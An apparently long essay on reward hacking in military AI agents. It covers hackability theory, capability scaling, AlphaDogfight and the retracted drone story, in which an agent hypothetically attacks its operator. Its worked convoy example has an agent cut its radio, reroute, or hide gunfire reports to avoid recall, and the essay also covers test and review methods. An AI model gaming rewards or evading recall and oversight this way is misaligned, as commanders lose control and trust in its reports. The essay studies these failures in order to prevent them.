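An agent can exploit a proxy reward when switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return, which measures what the designer wants. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

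Suppose the commander values supplies in the hands of the clinic's staff at 100 and supplies left outside the gate at 60, because some will be stolen. The proxy gives 100 points for either:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Hand the supplies to the staff | 100 | 100 |
| Leave them at the gate | 60 | 100 |
| Stay at base | 0 | 0 |
| Hand them over on 95% of missions, stay at base on 5% | 95 | 95 |

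Among the first three policies, the proxy is unhackable. It scores two of them as equal when one is better, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Adding the fourth policy, which chooses at random before setting out, makes the proxy hackable, because the proxy ranks that policy below leaving the supplies at the gate even though the random policy is much better for the clinic.

Skalse and colleagues prove that once the agent may use any policy, including random ones, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same return. This is because expected return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, so small changes in the probabilities can produce returns on either side of any tie. Considering only policies close to the best proxy score does not help, as the 95 percent mixture suggests, and neither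 does considering only nearly deterministic policies.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that for any finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy always exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Its example of a cleaning robot gives a rule of thumb: if each item is a separate yes-or-no choice, the items the designer omits must together matter less than any single item the designer keeps. Suppose a truck is worth 10 points, and the designer omits three courtesies to the townspeople worth 3 points each. The courtesies total 9 points, so saving the truck is still the better choice and the omission does no harm. At 4 points each, they total 12, and an agent that gives them all up to save the truck makes the wrong choice.

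The theorem still applies under an action mask, because the mask removes some actions but leaves infinitely many mixtures of the permitted ones. The mask does limit how bad the result can be. In the gate example, it keeps every policy out of the hospital zone.

The theorem rests on a definition that Skalse and colleagues call arguably too strict, and they point out that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts a reversal even if training would never move between the two policies, and it treats small losses like large ones. They write that care has usually been enough to avoid reward hacking in practice, but still recommend that designers treat a learned reward as a way to produce a policy in a controlled setting and validate that policy before using it.

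### Stronger agents can serve the commander worse

Whether an agent finds the reversals during training depends partly on how capable it is. Pan and colleagues tested this with nine deliberately flawed proxies in four simulations: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin treatment and Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on a separate true reward. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

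In one traffic task, an agent drives a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true reward depends on commute time, but the proxy rewards the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small neural networks merged and slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. A convoy rewarded for its average speed could similarly raise it by leaving its slowest truck at base.

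In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly, when a new kind of behaviour appeared. The type of flaw seems to have mattered. Putting the wrong weights on a correct list of goals did harm in only one case out of four. Replacing a goal with a different measure, or changing which goals counted, did harm in three out of four, and so did the single proxy that measured the right thing in only part of the area. Nine cases are too few to settle the point, but they suggest that designers should examine how the program measures delivery as well as how much weight it gives a truck.

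Besides network size, training time and the precision of the agent's actions also affected the true reward. Pan and colleagues classed a Riverraid proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement as harmless, but when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward eventually fell. In the traffic simulation, letting the agent choose its acceleration more finely lowered the true return and left the proxy return about the same. A convoy agent that looked safe after a short training run with four possible headings may therefore behave differently after a longer run with thirty-six.

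Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were simply bad measures of the true reward. In most cases the two were clearly positively correlated, even in trained agents that were hacking the reward. So a designer who finds that high-scoring early missions are usually good ones has learned little about what the agent will do once it gets better at scoring.

The researchers chose both the flaws and the true rewards in these experiments, so the figure of five out of nine does not measure how often an ordinary reward fails. In the insulin task, larger agents reduced the patient's medical risk, which is what the proxy rewarded. They failed only because the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money, and many doctors would have considered the proxy the better objective.

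Recent work has moved from showing that reward hacking happens to defining and reducing it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines it as taking actions whose proxy reward is far above their true reward, and proposes weakening learning where such errors are likely. The definition includes some harmless cases, since a proxy that adds 1,000 points to every first move overestimates all of them without changing the best policy. The remedy depends on knowing where errors are likely, so it could help with a reward fitted to officers' disagreements, but a hand-written zero for wheat comes with no estimate of uncertainty.

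Some newer planning aids use language models, which fail less visibly. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), these models rarely fail outright at the task, but learn to appear successful when evaluated without meeting the real aim.

### Eurisko's fleets

The oldest well-known military example does not involve reinforcement learning. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a tournament of Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which players design space fleets within a budget and a long set of rules. He used Eurisko, a program that applied and revised rules of thumb, to work through fleet designs. Its fleet of nearly a hundred slow, heavily armoured ships beat opponents who mostly had far fewer, larger ships. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again. By the usual account, the second fleet destroyed its own crippled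 ships because they would have slowed the rest.

Stories of Eurisko often leave out Lenat's part. Lenat steered the search and discarded poor results, and in a 1983 article he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko about 40 percent. The program also served its user's purpose, since Lenat wanted to win the tournament and did. The gap was between the rulebook and the kind of battle its writers had in mind. Blowing up damaged ships in a real battle would kill their crews, but the game didn't count crews.

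Eurisko shows that a search through a wargame's rules can find strategies that experienced players have missed, and that changing the rules may only redirect the search. Its results are not evidence of how often trained agents hack their rewards. The tournament's lesson for designers is that the simulator's rules, like the reward function, determine what an agent must sacrifice to win.

### Head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

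The agent that won the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020, built by Heron Systems, had practised in about 4 billion simulated dogfights, according to *AI Versus Ace*. Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent, but Heron's agent turned towards the enemy, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that the agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force and Navy training normally forbids pilots to come within 500 feet of each other or to attack head-on. The distance prevents accidents and keeps pilots from flying into the wreckage of a plane that has just exploded.

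*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the account by the Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran the contest, credits Heron's success to accurate forward gun attacks. The agent won all five fights against the F-16 pilot, mostly with quick kills as the aircraft first met. The pilot survived those early passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight, but still lost.

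The contest rewarded shooting down the opponent, and the agent did that, so this isn't a clear case of reward hacking, though some people have taken it as one. DeMay and colleagues don't give Heron's reward function, so we can't tell from their account whether its designers wanted a different style. The contest shows that an agent has no reason to follow a safety rule missing from both its reward and its simulator. An agent will keep clear of debris only if the simulator contains debris and flying through it lowers the agent's reward.

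The simulator also made the tactic easier. The agent knew the exact state of both aircraft at all times, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), DARPA's programme manager said the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. The manager didn't identify an artifact, but the suspicion was sensible because the agent had won so many fights in one simulator.

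DeMay and colleagues were wary of reward shaping when they trained their own opponents for the contest. They relied instead on practice against earlier versions of the same agent and on tasks of increasing difficulty.

Programme officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that learning agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*). The team added one before the agents flew live fights in the X-62A, a modified F-16. Some of the simulated wins may therefore have depended on manoeuvres that would have broken a real aircraft.

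Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a case study by one of the companies involved, lists further criteria for stopping a fight, including a floor of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet from other aircraft. Early in the flights, pilots complained that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, a milder version of the problem with Heron's attacks. Engineers added the pilots' suggested rule, which tied closing speed to distance, to the agent's training. Shield AI says that precision and safety improved at once. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's own safety trip system, which was separate from the agent, with letting engineers fly an updated agent within hours.

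The X-62A flights included nose-to-nose attacks, but the aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. According to a DARPA video reported by Breaking Defense (2024), the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. These are the programme's own statements, and the results of the fights are classified. The statements are reasonable evidence that engineers can make a learning agent respect a few measurable safety limits, with pilots on board and a separate system ready to intervene. They do not show which of these layers kept the aircraft within the limits, or whether the agent could follow a rule about whom to shoot.

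### The drone that did not attack its operator

The most famous military example of reward hacking is a story about a drone simulation that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in 2023. According to the society's write-up, quoted in Willison (2023), the simulated drone had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike. Training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. In the next part of the story, quoted in Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower instead.

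Hamilton then acknowledged that he had misspoken. According to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023), the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". The society's correction, reproduced in PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, still described the outcome as likely.

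Calling the story "likely" is an overstatement, because the story requires three conditions that few simulators would meet by accident. The simulator must include an operator and a tower that the drone can destroy, the drone must earn points for unapproved strikes, and it must try the attack often enough in training to learn that the attack raises its score. But the incentive behind the story is real, and the convoy example can show it without any shooting.

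Suppose the lawful road again gives a 60 percent chance of delivery, worth 100 points, and headquarters recalls 20 percent of missions at random soon after departure. A recall that reaches the convoy turns the trucks round automatically. An agent that earns points only for delivery then expects $0.8 \times 60 = 48$ points instead of 60, so recalls reduce its expected return by 12. It can avoid them by switching off the radio, or by taking a valley road that has no reception and a 55 percent chance of delivery:

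| Reward | Lawful road, radio on | Lawful road, radio off | Valley road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for any delivery | 48 | 60 | 55 |
| The same, minus 100 for switching off the radio | 48 | −40 | 55 |
| 100 for a delivery, but nothing if headquarters sent a recall | 48 | 48 | 44 |
| 100 for any delivery, 60 for a mission ended by recall | 60 | 60 | 55 |

With the first reward, the agent switches off the radio. The penalty in the second row works like the trainers' deduction in Hamilton's story. It blocks one way of avoiding recalls, but the agent can still gain the 12 points, so it moves to the valley. A person watching the convoy would see only a slightly odd choice of road.

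The last row makes the agent indifferent to recall by paying it what it would otherwise have expected to earn. If $q$ is the chance of a recall, $V$ the expected return without one and $K$ the payment for a recalled mission, the agent expects

$$(1-q)V + qK$$

This equals $V$ only if $K = V$, which here means 60 points. A fixed reward for being recalled works only at the start, because the convoy's expected return changes along the way. If a recall comes after the worst stretch, when the convoy expects 95 points, accepting 60 would lose it 35, so it again has a reason to avoid the message. If a breakdown has cut its expected return to 20 points, a recall would bring it 40 more than carrying on, so it has a reason to provoke one, perhaps by reporting gunfire. The reward therefore has to equal the expected return from the moment of the recall, which the program can only estimate.

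An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the radio working. If taking five minutes to repair the aerial might make the convoy miss its delivery, the agent will leave the aerial broken. The third reward is easier to adjust for this. If the designer deducts 10 points whenever the convoy drives on after headquarters has sent a recall, whether or not it heard the message, the expected return with the radio off falls to $0.8 \times 60 - 0.2 \times 10 = 46$. Keeping the radio on still earns 48, so the agent now does better with it on.

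This reward also fits the commander's purpose better, because a commander who recalls a convoy usually no longer wants the delivery. But the agent can still gain by keeping headquarters from sending a recall. If headquarters recalls convoys that report gunfire, an agent that controls its own reports may learn not to mention gunfire. The simulator should therefore report gunfire automatically.

Changing the default from permission to refusal would also help. In Hamilton's story, the drone could act once the refusals stopped, so silence amounted to permission. If a mask blocks every strike until approval arrives, the drone gains nothing by destroying the tower. Similarly, a convoy could be required to halt after ten minutes without radio contact, though an enemy could then stop it by jamming its radio.

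### The reply that these are ordinary bugs

Engineers may fairly answer that software has always had faults and that testing exists to remove them, and much of the evidence supports this. The X-62A team, for example, found that rules were missing and added them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is about much worse possible outcomes, but it says that the known examples of reward hacking typically produced unintended but benign behaviour. None of the military cases here involves a fielded weapon that harmed someone because its reward was wrong.

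But training is more likely than ordinary use to expose a simulator's faults. Suppose a bug occurs by chance in one mission out of 100,000. A thousand test missions with a scripted convoy have about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. An agent that practised as much as Heron's would meet it some 40,000 times, and if the bug raised the score, training would make the agent trigger it more often. Once the agent exploits the bug on every mission, a designer who watches a recording can easily see it.

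The sudden changes that Pan and colleagues found are harder to reconcile with the engineers' reply, because a team that tests a small agent thoroughly and then trains a larger one on the same reward can't assume that the results carry over. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing them with a trusted one. They measured how often a detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Each of their three detectors scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tasks. These were simple first attempts, and better detectors may exist by now.

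The reply is therefore most convincing for simulator faults, where everyone agrees on what the program should have done. It is weaker for a missing term, because the tester needs a fuller statement of the intent than the reward provides. If the testers of the Tiger Claw agent had used its own score, they would not have noticed that the score did not require anyone to seize Lion. Testing helps with unseen breaches only if it uses a different detector from training. The convoy that crosses the hospital zone between two checks would pass every test that checks at the same times.

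## Testing a reward before and after training

Testing a reward requires evidence from outside the reward, and the commander can supply some of it before training starts. Simple arithmetic reveals several kinds of fault before anyone spends days training an agent.

### Reading the numbers back to the commander

Suppose the reward gives 100 points for a delivery by dusk and nothing for a later one, and deducts 10 for each vehicle lost from a convoy of six. Without discounting, those numbers amount to instructions that any commander could accept or reject:

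- Lose five vehicles if the sixth can deliver by dusk.
- Treat a delivery one minute after dusk as worthless.
- Once the convoy is late, stop, because driving on can only lose vehicles.
- Set out even with a 60 percent chance of losing all six vehicles and delivering nothing.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe the calculation behind the last instruction. The designer takes a safe default, such as staying at base, and a gamble that can end well or badly. If $G$ is the total reward for each outcome, the reward function is indifferent between the default and the gamble when the chance of success $p$ satisfies

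$$G_{\text{default}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{failure}}$$

Here $0 = 100p - 60(1-p)$, so $p = 0.375$. The agent does better by setting out whenever its chance of delivery is above 37.5 percent, even if every failure destroys the whole convoy.

Knox and colleagues applied this test to nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, comparing a successful trip, a crash halfway and a car that stays parked. All nine rewarded driving more than staying parked at crash rates above the researchers' rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest did so at 2,000 times that teenager's crash rate. Only one of the nine came from a racing game, to which road-safety standards hardly apply.

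If the convoy's commander wants at least a 90 percent chance of delivery before taking such a gamble, total failure has to score −900. Six lost vehicles account for only 60 of those points, so the designer needs a separate deduction of 840 for losing the whole convoy. Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a penalty this large may teach an unskilled agent never to move. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training. Neither method changes what the commander has approved.

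Reading the numbers back also exposes double counting. If a second term deducts 5 points for each lost load of supplies, the total penalty for losing a loaded truck is 15 points, although the commander agreed to 10. Knox and colleagues include redundant terms in their eight checks, as a warning sign rather than proof of a fault.

### Doing nothing and going in circles

The designer should next work out the return for a convoy that never leaves base and compare it with the returns for some plainly bad missions. If the reward also includes 2 points for each kilometre of progress towards the clinic, a convoy that loses all six vehicles after 35 kilometres scores $70 - 60 = 10$, while one that stays at base scores 0. Seven of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined had this fault, giving a car that crashed halfway a higher total than one that stayed parked.

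Loops need a similar calculation. If a circuit takes $n$ steps and is worth $c$ points each time, and nothing ends the mission, repeating it forever is worth

$$c + \gamma^n c + \gamma^{2n} c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma^n}$$

The discount factor can determine whether a convoy gains more from endlessly repeating a four-minute circuit worth half a point than from making a delivery. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, the repetition is worth about 13 points, far less than a delivery. With 0.999, it is worth about 125, more than a delivery. A deadline lowers the value of repetition, but the designer should check the loop again whenever the discount factor or the deadline changes.

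*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the Tiger Claw reward that deducts 10 points for retreating across the wadi. An agent therefore gains nothing by crossing back and forth, apart from small effects of discounting.

### Ranking imagined missions

The commander can also rank a few imagined missions without seeing any points. The designer then scores the same missions with the reward and compares the two orders. For the convoy, the result might be:

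| Commander's rank | Mission | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delivers by dusk, loses no vehicles | 100 |
| 2 | Delivers an hour late, loses no vehicles | 0 |
| 3 | Delivers by dusk, loses four vehicles | 60 |
| 4 | Turns back at once, loses no vehicles | 0 |
| 5 | Never delivers, loses four vehicles | −40 |

The commander ranks the late delivery above the costly one because the clinic can wait an hour and the intent is to keep the road open for later convoys. The reward reverses that order, giving the costly delivery 60 points and the late one 0. It also scores the late delivery the same as no delivery. Both mistakes happen because a late delivery earns nothing.

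Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a number called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It counts the pairs of missions that the person and the reward put in the same order, $P$, and in opposite orders, $Q$. It also counts the pairs tied only by the reward, $X_0$, and only by the person, $Y_0$:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

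A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means complete reversal. Of the ten pairs in the table, eight agree, one is reversed and one is tied by the reward, so $\sigma = 7/\sqrt{10 \times 9} \approx 0.74$.

A designer could mistake 0.74 for a good result because the coefficient gives every pair the same weight. The reversal that would lose four vehicles counts no more than a disagreement over two nearly equal missions. The list of disagreements is more useful than the score. The coefficient can use an incomplete ranking, so a designer can leave out pairs on which commanders disagree. Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient if the missions start in the same way, because it does not change the order of the missions' total rewards.

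Giving 80 points to a delivery an hour late raises the score to 1. Any value between 60 and 100 would do the same, so the five missions are consistent with an hour's delay being as bad as losing anywhere from zero to four vehicles. The designer can narrow the range by asking the commander to compare the late delivery with punctual ones that lose one, two or three vehicles. If the commander would accept one loss to arrive on time but not two, the late delivery should earn between 80 and 90 points.

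Two small studies suggest that the coefficient helps. In the 2025 study, eleven practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions. With access to the coefficient, they picked one that trained a good agent 41 percent more often, and 82 percent of them preferred having it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20 percent if not.

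That difference is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparison group had only five people, and the reported average and standard error imply that one of them succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never. Both groups also worked hard for their results, adjusting the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

Some automated systems use a simpler version of the check. One of them, CARD, keeps a reward only if that reward ranks successful recordings above failed ones, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of methods in which language models write and revise rewards. The convoy's reward would pass if "successful" meant "delivered by dusk", because a ranking test can detect only the distinctions made by the person who labels the recordings.

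### What goes wrong when designers tune by trial and error

Most designers instead train an agent, watch it, adjust the reward and try again. All eight self-driving research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 percent had done the same.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small task. An agent on a grid had 200 steps and had to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. The participants chose only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Even so, 53 percent submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one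 layout.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and gave the agent 0.3 points for each step it was hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink for the rest of the episode. Most participants judged each situation by how good it was in itself, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. A convoy designer who thinks the same way could reward every minute spent in a safe position and so teach the trucks to stay parked there.

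The layout mattered too. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards were valid, compared with only 47 percent when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only the easy layouts would have approved some of the faulty rewards.

Tuning can also fit a reward to the training method. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did significantly better than their submission with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. A reward therefore needs new tests when the algorithm or discount factor changes, even if its values stay the same.

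These results come from one toy problem and one-hour sessions. A military team would have more time, but it would also have to choose far more than four numbers.

Knox and colleagues accept two reasons for changing a reward after watching the agent. The designer may be adjusting shaping terms that stay separate from the true objective, or the agent's behaviour may have shown people something about what they want. For example, a commander who sees the convoy drive through a wheat field and realises that crops matter has a good reason to add a term. A designer who halves the penalty for lost vehicles because learning is slow is acting for neither reason. Reviewers could tell these cases apart if every change came with a short written reason.

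### Watching more than the score

After training, the designer should log each part of the reward separately, because the total can hide what has changed. Suppose the convoy's reward includes a small term for good defensive positions, and the average mission scores as follows:

| Term | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery by dusk | 62 | 55 |
| Vehicles lost | −9 | −4 |
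| Good position | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 58 | 81 |

The convoy has learned to linger in safe places. Its total reward has risen by 23 points while the share of successful deliveries has fallen from 62 to 55 percent, so someone who saw only the total would have wrongly called the training a success.

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes an open-source simulator for long-range air combat with this kind of log built in. The simulator's reward is a weighted sum of terms such as survival, missile launches, evasion and victory, and a separate interface reports each term for diagnosis and plotting. Setting a term's weight to zero also stops the simulator from calculating it, which saves computing time. A designer who wants to measure something without rewarding it, such as shots fired without a warning, will therefore need a separate counter.

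Independent measures matter because an agent that has exploited its reward will do well on any measure that copies it. Möbius and colleagues judge plans in ReLeGSim, the German battalion simulator, by mission success, losses and time over many runs with varied starting conditions. They also draw heatmaps of routes, fighting and casualties. The first three measures closely resemble the simulator's reward, which covered capturing the target in time and keeping units alive, so they are poor evidence about gaps in that reward. The heatmaps are more independent. For example, they would show if every convoy left the road for the same fifty metres because the agent had learned where the simulator triggers an ambush. Neither the three measures nor the heatmaps count breaches of rules of engagement, because Möbius and colleagues built them to find weaknesses in plans.

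Even a measure that designers treat as the true standard can be faulty. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors rated recordings of trained robots. Nine of 67 policies for simulated humanoids earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies reached similar scores in the walking and crawling tasks by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

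Watching recordings has limits as well. The raters' judgments of whether the robot had succeeded had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark on simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 on tasks that involved caring for a patient. Force is hard to see on video. One robot meant to scratch an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Likewise, an officer who watches a replay of the convoy may see a car stop and the trucks drive on, but not whether the escort shouted a warning before it fired, so the simulator has to record that directly.

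When a recording looks wrong, the designer can edit it to test whether the reward is the cause. Knox and colleagues suggest changing the recorded behaviour just enough to remove the fault, then scoring both versions. If the convoy earns 81 points with a twenty-minute stop behind a warehouse and 74 without it, the reward encourages the stop.

### Searching for violations

Ordinary test missions rarely include the worst combination of circumstances, so the designer should use an automated search to find it. Dabholkar and colleagues did this for agents that commanded simulated Army units in StarCraft II. They assumed an attacker could intercept and slightly alter the agent's information about the battlefield before the agent chose its next orders. Agents trained with two common algorithms were highly vulnerable to small changes in both an attack scenario and a defense scenario. Partly trained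 agents seemed to resist the interference better than fully trained ones.

The study measured how much worse the agents fought, and it gave the attacker full knowledge of the agent's network, which a real enemy might not have. A test of rules of engagement needs to measure rule violations instead. The adversary could control traffic, civilians and enemy fighters in the simulator, and earn a point each time the escort broke a rule. It would look for situations such as a taxi that speeds up just as a gunman opens fire nearby. The tester has to limit the adversary to plausible situations, or the designer will learn nothing from the violations it finds.

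A scenario that looks easy can reveal more about a reward's faults than one that looks hard. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested a method that searches for environments likely to expose faults in a self-driving car's reward. The method improved the reward more than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty did. In one useful case, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles. The test used a simulated designer, so it doesn't show how well people would use the method. The result is still a good reason to test military agents in quiet scenarios as well as ambushes.

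The tester should also change the rules and the map, because new terrain can expose a faulty reward, as lava did for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In BVR Sim's transfer test, a policy trained only on the F-16 flew four other aircraft without retraining, with flight controls adapted to each, and won an average of 45.5 percent of its fights. A win rate measures skill but cannot show whether an agent still follows its rules in a new aircraft.

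Moving the hospital zone is the most informative change for the convoy. The tester should run each mission twice from the same starting point, once with the zone across the fastest road and once without it, as in the paired comparison that the Dutch game researchers recommended for commands. An agent that takes the fastest road both times has broken the rule, and one that avoids that road both times may not be responding to the zone.

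### What clean runs prove

Suppose the convoy completes 3,000 test missions without a breach. If it breaches on a share $p$ of missions, and each mission is independent, the chance of $n$ clean missions is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit is the breach rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 test missions produce no breaches, the upper limit on the breach rate is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate could be zero or just under the limit, which would mean almost ten breaches in 10,000 missions. A single breach in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

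This limit applies only to missions like those in the test. If 1 percent of the test missions included an ambush beside the hospital, the agent faced that situation only 30 times. Thirty runs without a breach put the breach rate in such ambushes below about 1 in 10, which is too weak a limit to rely on. The tester should set a minimum number of missions for each dangerous situation as well as for the whole test.

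The detector's accuracy matters as much as the number of runs. If it catches only one breach in ten, as in the earlier penalty example, 3,000 runs without a flag show only that the real breach rate is below about 1 in 100. Staging known breaches and counting how many the detector reports would show whether it misses too many.

Repeated testing also weakens the result. An agent with a breach rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 missions without a breach. If a team tests 20 such agents independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. A team that changes the reward after each failure and then reuses the same missions has a similar problem, because it is gradually fitting the agent to the test. The final test should use missions that nobody has used for tuning, and the team should report how many earlier versions failed.

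Testing against stricter limits soon takes much more simulation time. Sun and Tan's faster simulator runs 104 simulated seconds per real second for a fight between two aircraft. At that speed, 3,000 two-hour convoy missions would take about two and a half days on one process. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would require 300,000 clean missions, which would take about 240 days. More computers would shorten that time but would not make the simulated townspeople more realistic.

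### Who signs

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol governs legal review before such an agent controls a weapon. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state chooses its own procedure, and the article creates no outside body to check the result. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its own regulations require legal reviews of weapons.

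The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires systems to be designed and tested to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must complete engagements within limits of time, place and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A system that can't do so must end the engagement or ask its operator before continuing. For many autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve the system before formal development. The policy chief, the acquisition chief and the Vice Chairman must then approve it before fielding.

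The 2023 edition appears to still be in force, since the update ordered in June 2026 does not seem to be public. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for an update and points to continuing disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means, which affects who has to sign. The directive covers weapon systems, so an agent that chooses whom the escort shoots would probably fall under it, while one that only recommends a road would not. Article 36 extends to methods of warfare, but whether that includes software that only gives advice is less clear.

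Neither instrument mentions reward functions. A legal reviewer can still ask to see the reward function, because nobody can predict the effects of a weapon controlled by a learning agent without knowing what its training rewarded. The directive's ethical principles for AI also support this request, since they call for auditable methods and documented design. Testers can measure the agent's behavior against the directive's clause on intentions, although the clause sets no passing score. They could reasonably start with the imagined missions that the commander ranked, since the rankings record the commander's intentions before anyone has seen what the agent does.

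The reviewer's file should include the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode as well as the table of points, because any of these can change which road the convoy takes. Knox and colleagues found that only one of the ten driving papers they studied closely gave a full account of these settings, and they had to get the missing details from the researchers. The file should also include the action masks and the detector's error rates. It would make sense for the commander to sign the exchange rates, for the legal adviser to sign the prohibitions and the thresholds for opening fire, and for the testers to sign only for the results.

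The directive requires new tests when machine learning changes how a system operates, so a retrained agent would have to go back to the testers. But an agent that takes priorities and rules as inputs can change its behaviour without retraining. The original approval should therefore state the range of inputs the testers covered, and the software should reject inputs outside that range until someone has tested them.
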